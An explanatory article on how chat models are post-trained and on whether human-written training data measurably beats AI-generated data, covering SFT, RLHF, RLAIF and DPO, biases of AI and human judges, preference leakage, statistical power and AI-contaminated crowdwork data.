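# Human-written versus AI-generated training data for chat models: what human work measurably adds

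## How chat models are trained and where AI can replace people

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that its developer has trained in two rounds. The first round uses an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The second round, called post-training, is far smaller and turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Post-training needs example conversations and judgments of which reply to a message is better. People supplied most of both in 2022, but language models now supply much of them at a small fraction of the price.

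Human data, here, means training examples or judgments that people produced, whether they wrote, edited or labelled them. AI-generated data means examples or judgments that a language model produced. (Much of the literature calls it "synthetic data".)

### One prompt, from base model to assistant

In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* compared two models' responses to the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, a base model, continued with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. A web page might well list such requests together, so this was a reasonable guess at what came next, but it was useless as an answer. InstructGPT, GPT-3 after post-training, replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

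Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step from one behaviour to the other. Someone writes a good reply to the moon-landing request, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that this reply becomes more probable. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the reply, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces $y$ after $x$. SFT minimises

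$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the examples. Mechanically this is the same exercise as the first round of training, predicting the next word or piece of a word, except that the text now consists of requests followed by good replies.

SFT needs a complete, good reply for every prompt, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one. The next step is therefore to collect comparisons. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives two replies to the moon-landing prompt, one about astronauts in a big rocket and another that brings up orbital mechanics, and a judge picks the first. The prompt $x$, the winning reply $y_w$ and the losing reply $y_l$ form a preference pair.

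A simple preference pair records which reply won and leaves out by how much. To get from pairs to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It gives each reply a hidden score $r(x,y)$, called the reward, and derives from the two scores the probability that one reply beats the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

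The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rocket reply has a reward of 2.0 and the orbital one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the model predicts that annotators will prefer the rocket reply about 82 times in 100. Rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference between rewards matters. The model also assumes that all annotators share one set of hidden scores. In practice they differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring this can bias the estimated rewards.

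A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a reply. Training fits it to the preference pairs by minimising the average penalty $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $\phi$ denotes the reward model's parameters. With the scores above, the penalty for the moon-landing pair is 0.20; if the scores were swapped, it would be 1.70. Once trained, the reward model can score replies that no judge has seen, so a limited number of judgments can be used for a long training run.

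Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses those scores. The chat model writes fresh replies to the moon-landing prompt and thousands of others, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring replies more probable. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

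Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after SFT, $D_{\text{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from that copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. The penalty matters because the reward model is only an estimate. If it overrated exclamation marks, training without the penalty would teach the model to fill its answers with them.

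Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure but replaces the human judge with an AI judge, a language model that compares the replies. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) give the AI judge instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then the prompt and two candidate replies numbered 1 and 2. They record the probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as its next output, so a label can be 0.6 against 0.4, whereas a human label would simply pick one reply. They run each pair in both orders and average the results, because AI judges, especially small ones, tend to favour a reply for its position. A reward model then learns from these labels, and training continues as before. In a variant called direct-RLAIF, they drop the reward model and have the judge score each new reply from 1 to 10 during training.

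Direct preference optimization (DPO) also does without a separate reward model, by a piece of algebra. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution: the best model is the frozen copy with each reply's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

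$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible reply. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two replies to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs preference pairs and nothing else. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which compares how probable a reply is now with how probable it was in the frozen copy. The loss is then

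$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The two models are identical when training starts, so both logarithms are zero and the loss for the moon-landing pair is 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the rocket reply and halves that of the orbital one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the bracket comes to 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626. With a larger $\beta$, the same change would lower the loss further, so the model can reach a given loss while staying closer to its starting point. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get more weight in each update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

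### Five places for a person or a model

None of these formulas depends on who did the work. The winning reply $y_w$ enters the loss the same way whether a paid annotator or another language model chose it. Replacing human work with a model's is therefore technically trivial, and developers can do it separately in five places: the user's messages, the assistant's replies, the judgments, the edits and the written criteria.

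Real datasets mix human and AI work. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open preference dataset, 17 different models wrote the replies, and three to five people judged each pair. Other data comes from editing an existing reply instead of writing or ranking one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes annotators who picked the better of two replies and then improved it, so the edited reply ranked above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. Annotators could make the change themselves or have the model do it from their feedback, so a single edit can be part human and part AI. Written criteria tell a judge what "better" means. A rubric is a more detailed version that lists criteria for scoring a reply. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, the developers gave their AI judges almost the same guideline that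 their human annotators used.

### From paid labellers to AI feedback

The usual reference point for human data is InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors wrote replies for a supervised fine-tuning dataset of about 13,000 prompts. To train the reward model, they ranked four to nine replies at a time for 33,000 prompts, and ranking nine replies gives 36 preference pairs. The final reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but the contractors had to write the earliest ones because people seldom sent plain instructions to a base model. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to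 that of the same-sized GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

So even in the textbook case of human data, language models wrote the replies that people ranked.

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, December 2022) next used GPT-3 to do most of the human writers' work. The researchers began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, six written by people and two that it had generated in earlier rounds, and had it write more. GPT-3 then produced inputs and replies for the new tasks, and a filter removed any instruction that overlapped too heavily with an existing one. This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. In a sample of 200, one of the researchers judged 92% of the instructions to be valid tasks but only 58% of the replies to be correct. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on a benchmark of unseen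 language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for an early InstructGPT trained on human-written replies. The benchmark measures word overlap with reference answers, and the base model scored so low largely because it rambled and did not know when to stop. Much of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to answer at all, which it can apparently do even when many of the replies it learns from are wrong.

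*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term RLAIF for a method in which a model judged harmlessness using human-written principles, while people still judged helpfulness. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a full training recipe from Amazon that used no newly commissioned human annotation. A base model was fine-tuned on nine million examples from 17 public datasets, several of them full of replies by DeepSeek, Qwen and other models, and then went through seven further stages, ending with RLHF. The public datasets may still contain human annotation that somebody else paid for.

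In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert judges that AI-generated replies have largely replaced human-written ones for SFT, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. He finds the evidence on preference data mixed, since academic work reports comparable results from AI judgments, but the leading companies still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage.

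*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to replacing people everywhere. One model wrote both sides of each conversation and another judged the replies, though the researchers still designed the prompts and modelled the format on human datasets. The table compares this experiment with the earlier work.

| Work | User's messages | Assistant's replies | Judgments | Edits | Written criteria |
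|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Customers and contractors | Contractors for SFT, models for ranking | Contractors | None | Researchers |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3, from 175 human-written tasks | GPT-3 | None | None | None beyond filter rules |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers, for the harmful requests | Model | Model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | Model | Researchers |
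| Lee and colleagues | Existing human datasets | Existing datasets | Model | None | Researchers |
| Banerjee and colleagues, AI-generated data | Model | Model | Model | None | Researchers |

The claim that "AI-generated data matches human data" can refer to very different experiments. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, it would mean that AI *judgments* match human ones, on conversations and Reddit posts that people had already supplied.

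### Three questions about the value of human data

Even for a single stage of training, "does human data help?" can mean whether it is better than the same number of AI-generated examples, whether it is better than AI-generated data that costs the same, or whether adding it to AI-generated data improves the model. The answers can differ, and people who argue about human data are often answering different questions.

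The natural way to compare human and AI labels in an experiment is to use equal numbers of each. Lee and colleagues took existing preference datasets, trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs, and compared the resulting chat models. This design isolates label quality but does not account for price.

Human preference examples cost far more than AI-generated ones. Banerjee and colleagues put a human example at $1.30 and an AI-generated one for the same kind of task at about one cent, so $1,000 buys 769 human examples or roughly 98,000 AI-generated ones. The $1.30 is an estimate from one earlier crowdwork project and covers only the annotators' labour. Lambert puts human preferences at a dollar or more each, sometimes above ten. Earlier comparisons typically held the number of examples fixed, according to Banerjee and colleagues, but at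 these prices a human example could be much better than an AI-generated one and still be worse value for money.

When Wang and colleagues added their AI-generated examples to about 50,000 from a large human-labelled collection, the benchmark score rose from 49.5 to 51.6. This is evidence that AI-generated data can add something to human data. Testing whether human data adds anything to AI-generated data requires the reverse experiment, with a clear budget. Banerjee and colleagues kept the total budget of their mixed runs at $13,000, so on their helpfulness task each human example replaced about 130 AI-generated ones. A developer who already has a large AI-generated dataset and some money left would instead need to know whether adding a few hundred human examples would improve the model, and whether it would do so more than spending the same money on more AI-generated data.

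## How a gain is measured and what distorts the comparison

Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on human-written replies and another on AI-generated ones. To find out which copy is better, the developer usually gives both the same prompts and has a person or an AI judge pick the better reply each time. A copy's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, with ties usually counting as half a win. With 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties, the win rate is 55%, or 57% if the developer drops the ties. A win rate also depends on the opponent, so the same model might win 70% of its comparisons with a model from 2023 and 20% with one from 2026.

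On a rating scale, the judge scores each reply separately, say from 1 to 5 for how natural it sounds. Ratings let a developer compare many models at once and look at one quality at a time. But they can't distinguish between models when scores crowd at the top of the scale, as when nearly every reply gets full marks for being understandable.

Win rates and ratings measure how good a reply seems to whoever is judging. Benchmarks with checkable answers, such as maths problems or programs that must pass a set of tests, measure whether a reply is correct. They need no judge, but they are limited to questions of this kind and don't measure how clearly a reply explains its answer.

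Seeming good and being correct can come apart, even in the judges themselves. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gave 21 AI judges several tests, including MT-Bench and JudgeBench. On MT-Bench, a judge does well by agreeing with human experts about which of two replies is better. On JudgeBench, it does well by finding the objectively correct reply. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

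$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share to expect from luck, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. All 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where it found the right reply only two times in three. It predicted people's preferences about as well as the best judges did and was poor at telling right from wrong.

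Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can also be much lower than the raw agreement rate. Judges that matched the experts on about 85% of MT-Bench pairs had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance explains only part of that gap. If both sides split their verdicts evenly between two replies, they would agree half the time by chance, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, since the 85% excludes every pair that the experts called a tie.

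### How many comparisons a small gain needs

Even if two models are equally good, chance means that the measured win rate over many comparisons is rarely exactly 50%. For a true win rate $p$ and $n$ independent comparisons without ties, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and about 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. With 2,048 comparisons and a true win rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points and about 95% of results fall within 2.2 points of 50%, so a measured win rate of 52% is compatible with no difference between the models.

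Reliably detecting a true win rate of 52% takes more than twice as many comparisons. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting it (a "power" of 80%) and accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of untied comparisons is then

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.50} + 0.84\sqrt{0.52 \times 0.48}}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}900$$

where 1.96 reflects the accepted risk of a false alarm and 0.84 the desired power. If 30% of comparisons end in ties, the developer needs about 7,000 in all. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number.

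Popular tests are much smaller. Arena-Hard has 500 questions and AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805, so the same formula gives intervals of about 4.4 and 3.5 points either way. Yet *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median gap between adjacent models in AlpacaEval's top ten was 1.09 points in May 2026. Comparing two models question by question narrows the uncertainty, but a one-point gap is still weak evidence.

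The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the 2,048 comparisons come from 512 prompts with four raters each. If a prompt suits one of the models, all four raters will tend to prefer that model's reply. With a correlation of 0.3 between raters on the same prompt, the interval widens from 2.2 points to 3.0. Adding more comparisons also doesn't account for randomness in training, since the same data in a different random order can produce a slightly better or worse model.

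All of this concerns random error, which shrinks with more comparisons. A judge that consistently favors one side is a worse problem, because more comparisons only make the wrong result look more certain.

### How AI judges err

The position bias that Lee and colleagues had to average out can be severe. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four open-weight model families of 2024 assess every pair of replies in both orders, and the winner changed with the order in 55.4% of pairs. Random indecision alone can't explain this, because a judge that picks its real favourite with probability $p$ each time, regardless of order, would give different verdicts with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. The Gemma 2 judge changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, about the rate expected if it chose the first reply 88% of the time regardless of content.

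Newer judges vary widely in position bias, the tendency to favor a reply because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues showed judges pairs of replies in both orders and measured how far the first reply's share of wins differed from one half. The difference was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4, both released in early 2026, and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Repeating the test doesn't expose this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts every time, yet they were the two most biased of the 21 judges.

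Two studies differ on whether judge models favor longer replies. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011 for every judge) between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between two replies. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested pairs in which one reply was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The score was the share of verdicts for the longer reply minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, meaning it chose the shorter reply slightly more often. Both studies tested all three models. Padded pairs are the cleaner test of length, because the replies in ordinary pairs also differ in other ways.

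Formatting had an even larger effect. When Soumik gave the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type, four of the five strongly preferred the markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at +0.10. This bias can favor AI-generated data, because chat models tend to format heavily and a model trained on their replies can pick up the habit. It would then score higher for its formatting than a model trained on plainer human prose.

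Judges may also favour replies from models in their own family. A Qwen judge might prefer Qwen's replies simply because they are better, so Awuni and colleagues kept the replies fixed and changed the judge. Replies from the Yi family won 49.7% of the time with a Yi judge, which looks impartial by itself, but only 42.1% with judges from the other three families. Across all four families, a judge from the same family raised the win rate by an average of 6.7 points. The effect remained when they controlled for the verdicts of two human researchers who did not know which model had written each reply.

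Familiarity may partly explain this. The judges assigned about twice the probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a related model's text as in other text, and adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not treat that as proof of a cause. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a comparison of medical answers, found that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, which would fit with familiarity playing a part. Every judge in that study still ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did.

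Other studies have found little or no bias among judges towards their own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, but a Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.8. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no significant preference for any of three families, and *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark with leading models as judges, reports no strong pattern. The bias therefore has to be checked for the judge and task in question, rather than corrected by subtracting a standard seven points from every related model.

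### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour another company's model if that model learned from the judge's output. For example, if a small Mistral model trains on replies written by GPT-4o, it picks up GPT-4o's tone and layout, and GPT-4o then scores them highly when used as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this effect.

They took 30,000 prompts and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer all of them. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model, the "student", on each teacher's answers. The students competed in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with the teachers as judges. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate of teacher $i$'s student when teacher $j$ is the judge. The leakage score is

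$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right], \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

The score measures how much better students do when their own teacher judges them than they do on average across the two judges. If the students are evenly matched on that average, the score is the difference between the win rates the two judges give the same student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the student, it was 23.6%. That is about what one would get if GPT-4o's student won 62% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 38% when Gemini did.

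The score for Llama and Gemini was 16.4%, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was −0.1%, which means no leakage. A larger student, Qwen 2.5 14B, showed the same pattern. So leakage depends on the particular models, perhaps because some of them have similar preferences to begin with. Further tests with the GPT-4o and Gemini students showed that it also depends on how closely the judge is related to the model that wrote the training replies.

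| Judge's relation to the writer of the training replies | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's replies | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model of the same family and series | 8.9% |
| An older series of the same family | 2.8% |

Leakage also depends on the training method. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between replies and the students learned from those choices through DPO. Studies of who writes the replies are therefore more exposed to leakage than studies of who judges them. When Li and colleagues mixed human-written replies with the AI-generated ones, leakage fell in line with the AI-generated share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

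Asking the judge whether it recognises its student doesn't help, because the judges did about as well as random guessing. A small classifier, however, correctly identified which of the three students had written a reply 82% of the time.

In these experiments each student's teacher also served as a judge, whereas in a comparison of human with AI-generated data, only the model trained on AI-generated data can benefit from this bias. If a neutral judge's verdict would lie midway between those of the two teachers, a judge that had also written the AI-generated data would add about 12 points to that side's win rate. A model trained on human data that would win 55% of comparisons under a neutral judge would then win only 43%. This is close to the worst case, since it assumes SFT, a small student and the same model as teacher and judge. But the gains in dispute are often only a few points, so a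 smaller bias could also reverse the result.

### What the corrections fix

The standard remedy for position bias is to show every pair in both orders and count a tie when the verdicts disagree. This keeps position from favoring either model, but it also understates real differences. Suppose a model should win 60% of its comparisons. If 55.4% of the pairs become ties and the model wins 60% of the rest, its measured win rate is only 54.5%, with ties counted as half a win. A judge whose verdicts often change with the order can therefore make two different kinds of training data look equally good. The ties can also hide a judge's other biases. On the pairs where the verdicts agreed, Awuni and colleagues found a family preference of 21.1 points instead of 6.7, though they warn that those pairs are not a representative sample.

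AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts for length statistically, estimating what the win rate would be if both models wrote equally long replies. It doesn't adjust for formatting or tone. It can also overcorrect, since a longer reply is sometimes better because it is complete. When Soumik cut replies short, all five judges correctly preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

Better instructions help some judges. Soumik had them score each reply on five criteria, reason step by step, and judge the replies in both orders, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts by 11.5 points. The best combination of judge and method still agreed with people on only 71% of 400 comparisons, give or take about five points.

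Leakage is more stubborn. Li and colleagues collected pairs with human verdicts in which one reply came from a model related to GPT-4 by training. They then measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured that model than wrongly favoured its opponent. The difference was 17.8 points. Changing the prompt left it at 18.3, and paraphrasing the replies at 18.7. Calibrating the judge on a separate set of examples worked best and reduced it to 7.3. (Paraphrasing may still have some value: in another of their tests, rewriting replies to strip out their style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.)

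One precaution is to use a judge from an unrelated model family, or a panel of several judges. However, companies rarely disclose their training data, so a judge that seems unrelated may have learned from the same teacher model as one of the models it is judging. A panel's result also depends on which judges are in it. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes changed when they replaced a balanced panel with one in which a judge shared a family with one of the two models being compared. To know whether an AI judge can be trusted on a given task, a developer needs people to judge at least some of the same replies.

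### Two comparisons of human and AI dialogue

Two studies had people and AI judges rate the same dialogues, but both studies compared the text itself rather than models trained on it.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) used a negotiation training simulation. Professional designers had scripted both the learner's best choices and the simulated character's lines. A Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on 90 similar scenarios wrote an alternative line for 23 of the character's turns. Each of 38 participants went through about half of these turns, chose the line that fitted better, and then rated both lines on six qualities.

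Average ratings for the human and AI lines did not differ significantly on five of the six qualities, including overall quality, and the AI lines scored higher on use of background knowledge. But as the conversation went on, the human lines improved slightly and the AI lines got worse. On the five-point scale for overall quality, the gap shifted in favour of the human lines by 0.029 points per turn, or about 0.6 points over the whole dialogue. A test with only one or two turns, such as MT-Bench, would not have shown this shift.

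When people chose directly between the two lines, the human line won a majority in 20 of the 23 turns, with no significant trend over time. Support for the AI line varied widely and was 5% at turn 12 and 68% at turn 19. The conclusion therefore depends on the measure, since the same people reading the same lines produced a tie on average ratings, a widening gap on ratings by turn, and a steady human lead on preferences.

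Lu and colleagues then tried Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. Without examples, its scores for overall quality correlated at 0.63 with the participants' ratings of the human lines, but at zero with their ratings of the AI lines. Adding six examples of human ratings to the prompt raised the correlation for AI lines to about 0.66. With these examples, the judge found a similar divergence in three further scenarios, though it fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.067$). The human ratings come from a single scenario and a small model that is now well behind the state of the art, so the size of the decline may not carry over to current models. The judge's initial failure on AI lines is a more general concern, because a judge that looks well validated on human text can still be useless for assessing AI text.

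An AI judge also barely detected a gap between real and generated medical conversations. *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (Li, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) started from 256 recorded conversations with heart patients at a Chinese hospital. Two copies of the Qwen3 32B model, one playing the doctor and the other the patient, then generated 9,714 new dialogues. Three medical experts and an AI judge, DeepSeek-V2, rated 50 real and 50 generated dialogues from 1 to 10 on four qualities, such as whether the questions followed a proper clinical order.

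| Rater | Real dialogues | Generated dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 9.67 to 10 | 7.51 to 8.49 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 8.78 to 9.18 | 8.40 to 9.06 |

*(Ranges of average scores across the four qualities.)*

The experts' scores showed differences of up to two points, while the AI judge's showed differences of a few tenths. One likely reason is that another AI model had already scored each generated dialogue on the same four qualities during production, and any that scored below the average for real dialogues went back for rewriting. A second AI judge with the same criteria was therefore unlikely to find much wrong with them.

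The experts' ratings have weaknesses too. The paper doesn't mention blinding, so the experts may have known which dialogues were real, and their near-perfect marks for real conversations are a little suspicious. In another comparison in the paper, against weaker ways of generating dialogue, human evaluators gave this system between 9.17 and 9.56. Human ratings evidently depend a good deal on what other dialogues are being rated. The direction of the gap is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

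### How human judges err

AI judges are usually checked against human verdicts, which have biases of their own. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that people noticed fewer factual errors when a reply sounded assertive, and that their overall preferences gave factual accuracy too little weight. If AI-generated replies sound more confident than human ones, a human panel can favour them for their tone rather than their quality.

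People seem less easily impressed by formatting than AI judges are. Two annotators who saw 30 of Soumik's pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. With so few pairs, though, the true human figure could easily be 45% or 70%.

Carelessness is a more ordinary problem. Awuni and colleagues recruited three researchers with graduate training to label 400 pairs, and had to exclude one who reported high confidence almost everywhere, left no notes and barely agreed with the other two. The remaining two researchers agreed on 66.5% of the items, a kappa of 0.48. Such disagreement favours neither side, but it pulls win rates towards 50%, as an inconsistent AI judge does.

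### When human data contains AI output

Some training data collected as human work is made with AI. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media in September 2026, reports that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for having AI do the work. The article draws on internal documents and interviews with anonymous contractors, one of whom said people are dismissed for this "all the time". The rules for reviewers, who check other contractors' work, ban even Grammarly and AI translation. They also ban automated AI detectors as unreliable, so reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Reviewers must not tell contractors which signs they noticed. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

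This evidence shows that the practice reaches the suppliers of a leading laboratory, where the stakes and supervision are presumably higher than on an ordinary crowdwork site, but not how common it is. Cox also spoke to a contractor for various AI companies who chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

Researchers who buy data from crowdworkers also report receiving AI-written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. This figure counts researchers, not answers. It may be too high because researchers who had met the problem were probably more likely to respond, or too low because some of the other 56 may have missed AI-written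 answers. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimated that roughly 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used AI for written tasks. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in the survey.

The 44 mostly identified suspect answers by their AI-like writing style or implausible speed, and 28 mentioned each sign. Only five used automated detectors, which lose much of their accuracy when someone paraphrases the text. Of the 44, 57% excluded the suspect answers, but 14% kept at least some without special treatment. Many published "human" datasets may therefore contain AI text that their creators knew about.

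Writing style is no use when the worker's whole output is a choice between two replies. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, offer a method for this case that needs no correct answers. The buyer first has an AI model label the same comparisons, then groups them by the AI's verdict. Take all the comparisons in which the AI chose reply A. Two honest people will agree more often when they look at the same comparison than when they look at different ones, because each comparison contains something that both of them notice. Two workers who copied the AI will have answered A throughout the group, so they agree just as often on different comparisons as on the same one. A worker's score is

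$$\text{average of } \big[\,T(x_{i,q},\, x_{j,q}) - T(x_{i,q},\, x_{j,q'})\,\big]$$

where $x_{i,q}$ is worker $i$'s answer to question $q$, $j$ is another worker, $q'$ is a different question from the same group, and $T$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. (In the full method, $T$ can also count answers that merely tend to go together.) Copiers and random clickers both score around zero.

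Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 real preference questions by replacing some of the workers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. A randomly chosen honest worker outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best older methods. That is accurate enough to decide whose work to inspect, but not to justify dismissing anyone. The method works best when the buyer uses the same model as the cheats. The simulated copiers also took every answer from the AI, and a worker who consults it only on hard questions would be harder to catch.

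Contamination of human data with AI output usually makes human and AI-generated data look more alike than they are. If a share $c$ of the supposedly human examples is really AI output, and each example contributes equally to the result, a true gap of $g$ points shrinks to $(1-c)g$. If a third of the examples are AI output, a six-point advantage for human data appears as four points, and detecting it takes 2.25 times as many comparisons. A true advantage for AI-generated data would shrink in the same way. Random clicking and sabotage instead lower the quality of the human data alone, which makes the AI-generated data look better by comparison.

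This problem mostly doesn't affect human datasets from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but their preference pairs compare replies from much weaker models. The people who judge the final comparison can also cheat by pasting both replies into a chatbot and reporting its choice. If some of them do, the human check will reproduce the biases it was meant to catch.

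## Who writes the user's side of the conversation

The user's messages determine which kinds of requests a chat model is trained to answer. Training only on tidy, complete questions leaves out messages like "make it shorter" or "no, the other table". Developers can take these messages from logs of real users, pay people to write them, generate them with a model, or have one model play the user while another answers.

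Several large logs of user conversations are public. WildChat has over a million conversations from people who used ChatGPT models through a free public service. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million from a chatbot demo and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. ShareGPT collects chats that users chose to share. In other datasets, paid workers wrote the user's side. One example is HH-RLHF, for which Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to its models.

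Human-written prompts vary, and messages from paid writers are easy to tell apart from those of volunteers. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to guess which of seven datasets a conversation came from. Using only the user's messages, without telltale formatting, it was right 53% of the time, against 14% by chance. The crowdworkers' conversations stood out most. In a two-way test, a classifier distinguished them from ShareGPT conversations 97% of the time. The datasets also differ in when they were collected and which models people were talking to, so payment may not be the only reason.

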